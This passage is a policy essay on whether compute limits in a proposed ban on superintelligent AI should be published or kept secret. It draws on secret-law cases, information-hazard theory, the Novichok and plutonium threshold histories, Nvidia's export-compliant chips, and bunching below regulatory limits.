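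The European Court of Human Rights had already taken a stricter view of secrecy in 2008, when it ruled in an earlier case brought by Liberty that Britain had kept too much of its procedure for handling intercepted communications secret. Britain had argued that publication would make surveillance less effective. The judges pointed out that Germany had put comparable rules in a statute, and that Britain itself had later published parts of its own without apparent harm. The same comparison would be awkward for a government that classified an AI compute limit, since the EU has published a compute threshold for a less restrictive rule.

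The groups behind the GCHQ case also went to the European Court of Human Rights. In Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom, the court ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2018, and its Grand Chamber did so again in 2021. The Grand Chamber objected mainly to weak safeguards. Ministers, rather than a body independent of the government, approved the warrants, and the warrant applications did not state the categories of search term that analysts would use. The Grand Chamber found no violation in the way Britain received intelligence from other countries. But it was judging the law as it stood in late 2017, after Britain had put the arrangements disclosed to the tribunal into a public code, so it did not have to decide whether a signpost to hidden rules would have been enough on its own.

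Signposting suits surveillance because its targets do not have to do anything to comply. The Strasbourg court has said for decades that citizens need not be able to predict when the state will intercept their calls, since they could then change their behaviour to avoid it. An AI ban is meant to change what companies do, so they would need more information than a signpost alone provides.

### American law on agency secrets

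In the early 1930s, US agencies issued so many rules in so many places that government lawyers twice took cases to the Supreme Court before discovering that the regulation at issue had changed or no longer existed. Congress responded in 1935, Manes writes, with the Federal Register Act, which set up an official gazette for presidential orders and agency rules. The act lets the president decide which orders must appear there, except that documents that "prescribe a penalty" must always be published. A president who wanted to hide the compute limit in a superintelligence ban could argue that the public statute prescribes the penalty and the limit only helps officials apply it.

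The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 goes further by requiring agencies to publish their general rules and interpretations, and to release other records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co. (1975), the Supreme Court considered memoranda in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board explained their decisions on whether to pursue complaints against employers and unions. The board wanted to withhold them under the exemption for internal deliberations. The court ordered it to release the memoranda that had ended a case, because they amounted to the agency's working law, meaning the rules and interpretations it applied. The court said the act showed a "strong congressional aversion" to secret agency law.

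Lower courts later narrowed this doctrine. Manes found that the federal appeals court in Washington applies it only when an agency has expressly adopted a legal opinion as its own policy. An agency can therefore follow an opinion for years and keep it secret by never expressly adopting it. Several trial courts have also held that the doctrine does not apply to properly classified records or to certain law enforcement records. If officials lawfully classified an AI threshold, someone who requested it under the act would probably lose, even though the threshold was plainly working law.

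### Documents that would help people evade the rules

For thirty years, American agencies could also withhold some documents because readers might use them to get around the law. This rule came from Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1981. Michael Crooker had asked for a manual that taught the bureau's agents how to carry out surveillance. The Freedom of Information Act exempts records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", which ordinarily means matters like parking and sick leave. The court extended the exemption to internal documents whose release would significantly risk helping people evade federal law.

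Even then, the judges first checked that the manual was not secret law. It passed because it covered how agents should watch suspects, and did not define what was illegal. An AI threshold would probably have failed that check, because it defines which training runs are crimes.

The Supreme Court ended this use of the exemption in 2011. Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, had asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far an explosion at a local weapons depot might reach. The Navy refused, saying the maps could help an attacker. In Milner v. Department of the Navy, the court ruled eight to one that "personnel rules" meant rules about employees. The justices recognised the security concern but told the government to rely on other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

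Those other exemptions still let agencies withhold properly classified information and anything that another statute makes confidential. Agencies can also withhold law enforcement techniques, guidelines for investigations or prosecutions if releasing them would help people break the law, and law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life.

The remaining exemptions matter for AI because they apply differently to the two worries about publishing a threshold. If officials fear that a hostile state could learn from the number, they can try to classify it. If they fear that American companies will build just below the limit, they would find it harder to justify withholding the number. Since Milner, the risk of evasion has not been enough to exempt an ordinary agency rule. The exemption for enforcement guidelines might cover a memo on which training runs to investigate first,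 but it would be hard to apply to the definition of the offence.

The act also bars an agency from using an unpublished rule against someone, unless that person had actual notice of it. Private letters to AI companies would count as actual notice. Courts have weakened the protection further by asking people to show that they would have acted differently if the agency had published the rule.

### The airport rule that nobody could show

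The US Constitution gives stronger protection than the act, but mainly in criminal cases. Manes concludes that due process forbids prosecuting anyone for breaking a secret law. Where the only penalty is a fine, courts usually accept a private warning to the company as notice. A court might therefore uphold a fine for exceeding a secret compute limit if the company had received a letter, but reject a prison sentence for exceeding the same limit if it had not.

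John Gilmore's lawsuit tested this protection where it is weaker. On 4 July 2002 he tried to fly from Oakland, California, to the Washington area without showing identification. One airline employee guessed that the rule requiring it came from the aviation regulator, another said it was a law, and a supervisor called it airline policy. He tried again at San Francisco, where a security official said he could fly without identification if he accepted a more thorough search. Gilmore refused and sued. Another employee had told him that the rule was in government security directives that passengers could not read and that officials revised as often as weekly and sometimes passed on orally.

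In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (Paez, 2006), the federal appeals court ordered the government to hand over the directive, read it in private, and ruled against Gilmore. The court gave two main reasons why the secrecy did not violate due process. Gilmore faced no criminal penalty and was only kept from boarding. Airline staff and a sign at the counter had also given him actual notice of what he had to do, though nobody had shown him the text. The judges added that the directive set clear standards for airline staff. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

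The outcome in Gilmore is hard to reconcile with Heinrich. Both men were passengers who could not read the rule that kept them off a plane. The European judges asked whether the text had appeared in the Official Journal. The American judges asked instead whether Gilmore knew how to comply, and he lost partly because his rule was easier to explain at the check-in counter.

In 2010 civil liberties groups sued the US government over its plan to kill an American citizen in Yemen, and objected that the rules for such killings were secret. The government replied that disclosure would harm national security, and that someone with an operational role in a terrorist group had notice because he already knew that he might be killed. The court dismissed the case on other grounds. A prosecutor could likewise argue that anyone who trains one of the largest models in the world knows that a ban on superintelligence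 may apply. This argument might work against a company that used a hundred times more compute than its rivals, but not against one that exceeded an undisclosed limit by 5%.

### Duties on individuals and instructions to officials

Courts are most willing to accept secrecy for rules on how officials do their work, and least willing for rules that prohibit conduct, particularly if breaking them is a crime. For example, the EU can keep secret how scanners operate, and American agencies can keep secret how they investigate suspects.

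Lumba shows why a rule's official addressee does not settle whether it must be published. The Home Office's instructions were addressed to caseworkers but determined who stayed in detention. A compute threshold could also be written as an instruction, such as "prosecutors should treat any run above 10^24 FLOP as an attempt to build superintelligence". In practice it would still define the offence, and the judges in Heinrich refused to let that kind of drafting decide whether a rule had to be public.

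Gilmore is the main exception, since he lost even though the hidden directive imposed a requirement on passengers. The court reasoned that he risked only missing his flight, and that the rule, to show identification or accept a search, was simple to explain without the document. Neither reason would help a government much with a secret AI limit. People who broke the Sanders ban could go to prison, and a government can't tell a company to keep its training runs below a certain size without telling it the size.

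Publishing a lower threshold above which everyone must ask for approval would avoid this problem, because a company could obey the law without knowing exactly where inspectors start to refuse. That would probably satisfy the reasoning in Gilmore. Under Lumba, British officials would also have to tell applicants enough about their criteria to let them argue for approval, unless there were a compelling national security reason not to.

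## Does a published threshold reveal where the danger lies?

A government that withholds a compute limit on national security grounds should be able to explain what a hostile reader would learn from seeing the limit. That depends on what the reader already knows and how close the limit is to the point where danger begins.

### Weighing the harm of true information

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without further help, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options and don't know which will work, so even a hint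 about where to look can save them effort.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP contains no design details and no new idea, since AI developers have said for years that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Publishing it could still create an attention hazard by leading readers to think that something important happens near that size, but the hazard is weak while many other figures in the same range are public.

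Bostrom leaves aside the benefits of publishing, but the law professor Peter Swire weighs them against the harm in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He starts from two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from a wartime poster. In his model, whether to disclose depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

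| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: publish, so that others can find and fix faults | Information sharing: a hard case, where telling only trusted defenders may be best |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

Under an AI ban, the attackers would be states or groups trying to build a forbidden system. The defenders would include inspectors, other governments and companies that want to comply. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to act. Publication works better when there are many defenders and no way to inform them without also informing attackers. By this reasoning, private notice might be enough for the 10^24 FLOP limit but not for the 16-chip limit.

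Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses much of its value when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt, as hackers do with firewalls. A foreign government could not submit training runs to the coalition's inspectors, but it might hear which runs they had approved or refused. Suppose it knew only that the secret limit lay between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If each decision it heard about halved that range on a logarithmic scale, four decisions would narrow the range from a factor of 1,000 to about 1.5. Real decisions would rarely be so informative, but officials would have to keep them secret as well as the limit.

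There is some direct evidence that disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets. But a description of a software flaw shows an attacker where to break in, so the finding is more relevant to a published ban on a particular training technique than to a compute limit, which does not explain how to build anything.

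### The nerve agents that governments left off the list

Governments faced a similar choice when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The treaty bans using any chemical's toxicity to harm people. Its public schedules also list chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

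By the 1990s, Western governments knew that the Soviet Union had developed a new class of nerve agents, the Novichoks, but they did not try to have the agents listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, give two reasons. A listing might have exposed how the governments had found out, and it would have advertised a new kind of weapon to countries that did not have it.

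The general ban still covered the omitted agents, but states did not have to declare work on them, and the people who might have to respond to an attack knew very little about them. In 2011 scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, looked into the rumours and could not confirm them. Even in 2018, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), there was no verifiable public information on how to treat victims, detect the agents or protect against them.

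The secret came out anyway when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the agents in a book that Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. That June, in a nearby town, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

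The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia made a rival proposal and later dropped one disputed element from it. The member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

Listing Novichoks in 2019 revealed much less than it would have in 1993, but it still showed which published accounts of them governments took seriously. Kelle notes that those accounts had contradicted one another and that outsiders could not verify them. The OPCW remained cautious. It does not call the listed chemicals Novichoks in its technical documents, and by April 2020 it had not released its advisers' report on new nerve agents. It also kept the details of Russia's proposal private, but the US Commerce Department revealed them when it asked companies how the additions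 would affect their business. An agency consulting industry about an AI technique it wanted to ban would have the same trouble keeping the technique secret, since companies could not comment without knowing what it was.

The listing also helped defenders. States now had to declare relevant facilities, and the OPCW added data on several of the new chemicals to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. This fits Swire's category of information sharing, because disclosure could help both attackers and defenders. Governments might have done better in the 1990s by keeping the agents off the public list while telling trusted laboratories how to detect them.

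It is hard to judge whether the original silence was worthwhile. It may have kept some country from pursuing these weapons, but nobody would see a programme that never started. The drawback is easier to see, because for more than twenty years the inspection system did not cover a class of weapon that several governments knew about.

A precise list also shows readers what it leaves out. Costanzi and Koblentz urged governments to add related chemicals that the amendment had missed, because someone could develop variants outside the schedules. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related but unlisted agent. Kelle offers no evidence that the poisoner chose the agent because it was unlisted, and the general ban already covered it.

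An AI ban could combine a general prohibition with a list in the same way. Under the MIRI draft's general ban, the parties could leave an especially revealing technique off the public list without making it legal to build superintelligence that way. But researchers would then have less warning that work on that technique might break the law.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its published "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency uses this figure to inspect often enough that nobody could divert that much between visits unnoticed.

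Critics have said for decades that 8 kg is too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a report for an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the agency's values "technically indefensible" and proposed 1 kg for plutonium. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reportedly contained only about 6 kg. The US government had long classified the minimum amount needed for a bomb, but by 1995 it let its weapons experts acknowledge that 4 kg could be enough. American nuclear regulators already required their strictest security for anyone holding 2 kg.

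A hostile reader could therefore find three official figures for plutonium, 8 kg, 4 kg and 2 kg, without learning exactly how little a bomb needs. Each figure had a different purpose. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the IAEA's 8 kg allows for material lost during manufacturing, while the US Energy Department reaches 4 kg by making different assumptions about the adversary. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower figure because terrorists might not be able to do what expert designers could. The compute needed for a dangerous AI system also depends on the team, because some teams have better algorithms than others.

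Cost helped keep the IAEA's plutonium figure high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the agency's current values to 1977, when an advisory group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. In 1994 an IAEA spokesman admitted that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said its member states set the benchmarks, and lower ones could easily double the $68 million it spent each year on inspections. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg, where it remains, to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often.

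The threshold reveals more about the inspectors than about bombs. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and operators can measure it to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. With a threshold of 1 kg, inspectors would demand a full clean-out within the first year, but with a threshold of 8 kg they would wait about five years. Knowing this would help a state planning to cheat. The IAEA replied that diverting less than 8 kg was still risky because its inspectors had some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount.

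The error may have been partly deliberate. A 1994 *New York Times* article, which Cochran and Paine reprint, reported that weapons experts thought the rules were probably skewed by disinformation meant to persuade would-be nuclear states and terrorists that bombs were hard to build. The experts also suspected that the rules were meant to keep controls loose enough for the nuclear industry to grow. If they were right, the public number helped hide the real one, but it also misled people who were trying to prevent proliferation. American intelligence estimated that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought the estimate relied on the old rule of thumb, and that with better techniques the same material could make five or more.

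Officials can hide the danger point more safely by setting an AI limit too low than by setting it too high. Someone who reads that training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal learns that officials want to stop runs of that size, but not how large the safety margin is. Models above that limit are already in use, so nobody would mistake it for the amount of compute that produces superintelligence. A wide margin also bans harmless training runs, but it lets a government publish the rule without publishing its best estimate of where catastrophe begins.

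### Which AI thresholds give away the most?

The table ranks possible AI thresholds from least to most revealing, assuming that officials publish the threshold but not their reasons for choosing it.

| Published threshold | What an outsider could learn | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How large a cluster inspectors are willing to ignore | Help with evading inspection |
| Training compute | Roughly what size of run concerns officials | Weak attention hazard |
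| Subject and pass mark of a test | Which abilities concern officials, and how much ability is too much | Attention hazard |
| Full test questions | Which specific problems the testers think matter | Data and idea hazards |
| Detailed list of forbidden techniques | Which methods experts expect to work | Idea hazard, and a data hazard if the list explains them |

A change in a compute limit could reveal more than the limit itself. If the coalition suddenly cut its limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, other governments might suspect that someone had found a way to train models ten times more efficiently. Officials could reduce this risk by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, in line with expected improvements in algorithms. A routine cut would then reveal very little, though an emergency cut would still attract attention.

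Publishing the subject of a test usually carries little risk, and companies such as Anthropic already do it. The questions are more sensitive because experts may write them about the steps where amateurs most often fail. A reader could use a good set of questions as a study guide even without the answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a different reason for secrecy in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. Companies could do this even when the questions are harmless, whereas the danger of teaching outsiders about weapons applies only to some subjects. An evaluator that keeps everything secret should therefore say which reason it has, since a worry about manipulation would not justify hiding harmless questions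 that it no longer uses.

Test results need separate treatment from thresholds because someone seeking help with a weapon would want to know which model had scored highest, especially if anyone could download it. The US Energy Department has made this distinction in research on verifying nuclear warheads. Eckroade's *Declassification Determination* allows researchers to publish a detection threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235, while measurements of real weapon components remain classified. An AI regulator could likewise publish a threshold and withhold the scores of particular models.

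**Techniques.** The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It restricts research on, among other things, training methods designed for consumer hardware. This reveals little about how to escape monitoring, because anyone who wanted to avoid a monitored data centre would think of using ordinary computers anyway. The risk grows as the list becomes more precise. If the treaty's Research Controls division moved one named method from "controlled" to "banned", readers would reasonably conclude that the method worked.

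The draft also forbids anyone to publish or teach banned research. A detailed public list of banned methods could come close to breaking that rule, yet researchers cannot avoid a banned method without knowing what it is. This conflict is greatest for the most sensitive entries. Publishing broad categories and answering specific questions privately would help, provided that researchers could tell from the categories when they needed to ask.

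### What secrecy itself gives away

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, which signaled that the article was worth reading. The government later dropped the case as moot.

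A government could make the same mistake with an AI threshold if it published its compute limit each year for three years and then classified the fourth. Rivals would want to know what had changed. Classifying every limit from the start would reveal less, because rivals would see the same secrecy whether or not officials had discovered anything. But it would also hide limits that were safe to publish, which is the overuse of secrecy that Goitein fears. A compromise is to decide in advance which kinds of detail are secret, such as all test questions on biological weapons, and to apply that rule even to questions that seem unimportant.

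A classified threshold may also not stay secret long enough to justify classifying it. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. One of its examples is the 2015 theft of records on 22 million US government employees and family members. An AI threshold shared with companies could leak from any of them, so the risk rises quickly as more companies learn it. If, for illustration, each of six companies had a 5% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it stayed secret for four years would be 0.95^24, or about 29%, compared with about 81% for one company.

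Researchers elsewhere may also discover a forbidden technique without any leak. Bostrom suggests that a country more than about one generation ahead of its enemy in military technology may be unable to keep that technology secret. If AI is similar, classifying a technique would delay its spread longest when few outsiders were close to finding it. Officials would have to keep checking what outside researchers had published and release the entry once the technique was common knowledge.

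## Do developers engineer to just below published limits?

The best-documented example of designing to a published limit is Nvidia's response to US export limits on the chips that train AI models. Officials published a limit in 2022 and rewrote it in 2023, and each time Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, designed a new product that stayed under it.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. The government had already sent notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The public rule covered chips that could both perform at least 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second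 (GB/s) or more, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 reached both figures. A month after the rule was issued, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering China a new chip, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported attempt by a US company to make advanced processors for China that followed the new rules. Nvidia had cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, as Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* explains, and left the rest of the A100 essentially unchanged. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said that the A800 met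 the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

In 2023 Nvidia did the same to its faster H100. It would not disclose exactly how the Chinese version, the H800, differed, but its connection ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The H800 complied with the US government's rule, which was meant to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the best Chinese models.

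BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023 to cover chips that had stayed below the old limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quoted the agency. Baker McKenzie notes that the new rule dropped the connection speed and relied on two other measures. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to match one restricted chip.

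Any chip with a total performance of at least 4,800 now needed a licence. A data-centre chip also needed one if its total performance was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its total performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Simpson Thacher (2023) expected these limits to catch both the A800 and the H800. In *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), Rhodium Group thought the government was telling chip designers not to bother making special versions for China, because "the rules will catch up".

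Nvidia still made another such chip, the H20, with a total performance of 2,368, just over 1% below the limit of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9. The limits no longer covered connection speed, so Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s.

| Chip | Published limit it stayed under | What Nvidia reduced | What Nvidia kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connection of 600 GB/s | Connection, from 600 to 400 GB/s | The A100's processing speed |
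| H800 | Connection of 600 GB/s | Connection, from 900 to 400 GB/s | The H100's processing speed on AI work |
| H20 | Total performance of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | Processing speed, by about 85% | The full 900 GB/s connection, and more memory than the H100 |

Nvidia's second redesign reduced training performance far more than its first. An A800 could do nearly everything an A100 could, but a company training a model would need six or seven H20s to match the raw speed of one H100. The H20 was much better at running finished models. That work depends heavily on memory, which BIS's 2023 rule did not measure, so Nvidia could comply without limiting it.

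In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, rather than through a general rule, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it wrote off about $4.5 billion in stock and orders it could no longer use. So Rhodium Group was right that the rules would catch up, but Nvidia had good commercial reasons to build the chip in the meantime.

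After that, trade policy changed the limits more than engineering did. The government agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for much faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, if they stayed below a total performance of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 GB/s, which added memory to the measures. By late 2026 officials were also considering who used the chips' computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November that a new rule required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are.

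### Missiles and cars

Arms exporters have worked around a public limit for much longer. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement from 1987, commits its members to a strong presumption against exporting any missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A looser control applies to missiles that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia jointly developed the BrahMos cruise missile and declared a range of 290 km.

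India joined the regime in June 2016, which made it easier for Russia to help with a longer-range missile. By March 2017 the partners had tested a BrahMos with a reported range of 450 km. The quick change suggests that the 300 km limit, more than any engine or fuel difficulty, had determined the earlier declared range.

A declared range is also easier to manipulate than a chip's speed, which any buyer can measure. To limit this, the regime requires members to judge a missile by the furthest it could fly when fully fuelled, ignoring restrictions such as the reach of its control signals, and to consider whether a user could trade payload for range. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it accepted each developer's own figure for training compute, which is one reason the MIRI draft puts inspectors on site.

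Carmakers respond to much smaller rewards. The US gas guzzler tax rises in steps, so a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon escapes it and a car rated at 22.4 costs its maker $1,000. In *Car Notches* (2012), the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found more cars just above such cut-offs, where the tax is lower, than just below them. If carmakers had ignored the steps, the numbers would have been about equal. Sallee and Slemrod found the same pattern in the fuel-economy labels on new cars, which round to the nearest whole number, so an extra tenth of a mile per gallon can raise the displayed rating by a full mile per gallon.

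Those cars did use slightly less fuel, so the carmakers met the purpose of the tax, though only barely. An AI company that planned a run just below a compute limit would do much the same, if compute was a good measure of danger. Officials who set a safety margin should expect some companies to go right up to the limit. Threshold engineering does harm when a company lowers the measured quantity without reducing the danger, as Nvidia did with the A800.

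### Why most Claude models fell below California's limit

Two public compute limits already apply to AI models, although neither bans anything. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the other by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review, anyone who has trained such a model must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

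*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warned of "scope creep", meaning that the California law would cover more and more models as computing improved and investment continued. But in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

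A company trying to avoid SB 53 would also train below 10^26 FLOP, so the figure alone is not enough to establish Anthropic's motive. The rest of the evidence suggests that better algorithms let Anthropic train stronger models with less compute than the limit. Nvidia stopped about 1% short of a limit and slowed parts that its customers wanted to be fast, but Anthropic could have escaped the law without going far below 10^26, and its models got better. Anthropic also supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

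Anthropic may have other reasons to want a lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the change would burden small developers and help well-funded laboratories. That advantage might explain why Anthropic lobbied for the change, but it would not explain why Claude models needed so little compute.

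Staying below the limit would not have gained the company much either. A developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer under SB 53, and Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that the largest Claude models could still be above the limit.

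Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further than McCandlish. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and for producing training data. A limit on single runs does not cap the total compute used for those purposes.

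A ban would have this problem even if every company followed it in good faith. How quickly it becomes serious depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates differ widely. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues used comes from data up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and includes improvements in post-training. The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to offset Anthropic's proposed cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at each rate.

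| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP achieves what 10^26 did |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

### Looking for bunching in compute data

If developers were aiming just below the public limits, training runs would cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, with a gap above. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects estimates of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Claude 2, 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B, 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5. None of these is close enough below a limit to look suspicious. But these models were trained before either law imposed any duties, so their developers had little reason to aim just below the limits.

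Newer models would make a better test, but outsiders do not know how much compute they used. AI laboratories usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish admitted that even Anthropic's general statement hurt the company competitively. Four days before that statement, Sacks had placed the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models but now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26. An estimate off by a factor of three cannot show whether a developer stopped 5% short of a limit.

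Sallee and Slemrod could detect bunching because anyone can look up a car's fuel economy to a fraction of a mile per gallon. To let outsiders do the same for AI, a government would have to publish both the limit and how much compute each model used. Inspectors could do the check privately if they had exact figures from every company.

Even a clear absence of bunching today would be weak evidence that developers wouldn't bunch under a ban. A developer that crosses California's limit has to write reports and follow safety rules, which a large company can easily afford. Under a ban, it could lose the product, and its executives could go to prison. Engineers also choose the size of a training run before it starts, so they can plan to stay under a compute limit. Many companies would probably plan runs just far enough below the limit to avoid crossing it by accident.

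### Rules against deliberate avoidance

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The figure is public, so in 1986 Congress made it a separate crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. The offence applies even if the money was legally obtained.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash towards the debt. After the casino explained that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that a defendant was trying to avoid the report.

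Ratzlaf's purpose was easy to see because he visited several banks in a day to buy small cheques for one debt. An AI developer's purpose would be much less clear, because companies use more efficient training methods to save money, and the same methods also keep a run below the limit. To enforce the MIRI draft's rule against evasive training methods, an inspector would need something like an internal email that gave the limit as the reason for using them.

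The structuring law has also hurt people who were not hiding anything. Some small businesses regularly deposited just under $10,000 for innocent reasons, and the tax authorities seized their accounts. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general reviewed a sample of seizures and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned money. Congress later restricted these seizures. An AI regulator that treated every run slightly below the limit as suspicious could make the same mistake.

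Counting rules apply regardless of motive. A bank has to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and treat them as one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes the same approach for AI models. If a developer trains an existing model further, the compute for both stages counts. If a developer uses a large model to produce training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one. An inspector needs only accurate records to apply the rule. The rule doesn't account for better algorithms, though, because a more efficient run uses less compute.

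### Revising the number

The A800 was on sale for about a year before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap that had allowed it. BIS could have acted sooner, but it used part of that time to consult. It received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and worked with its technical advisers on the new measures, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A public limit lets a government get this kind of help from people outside the affected companies.

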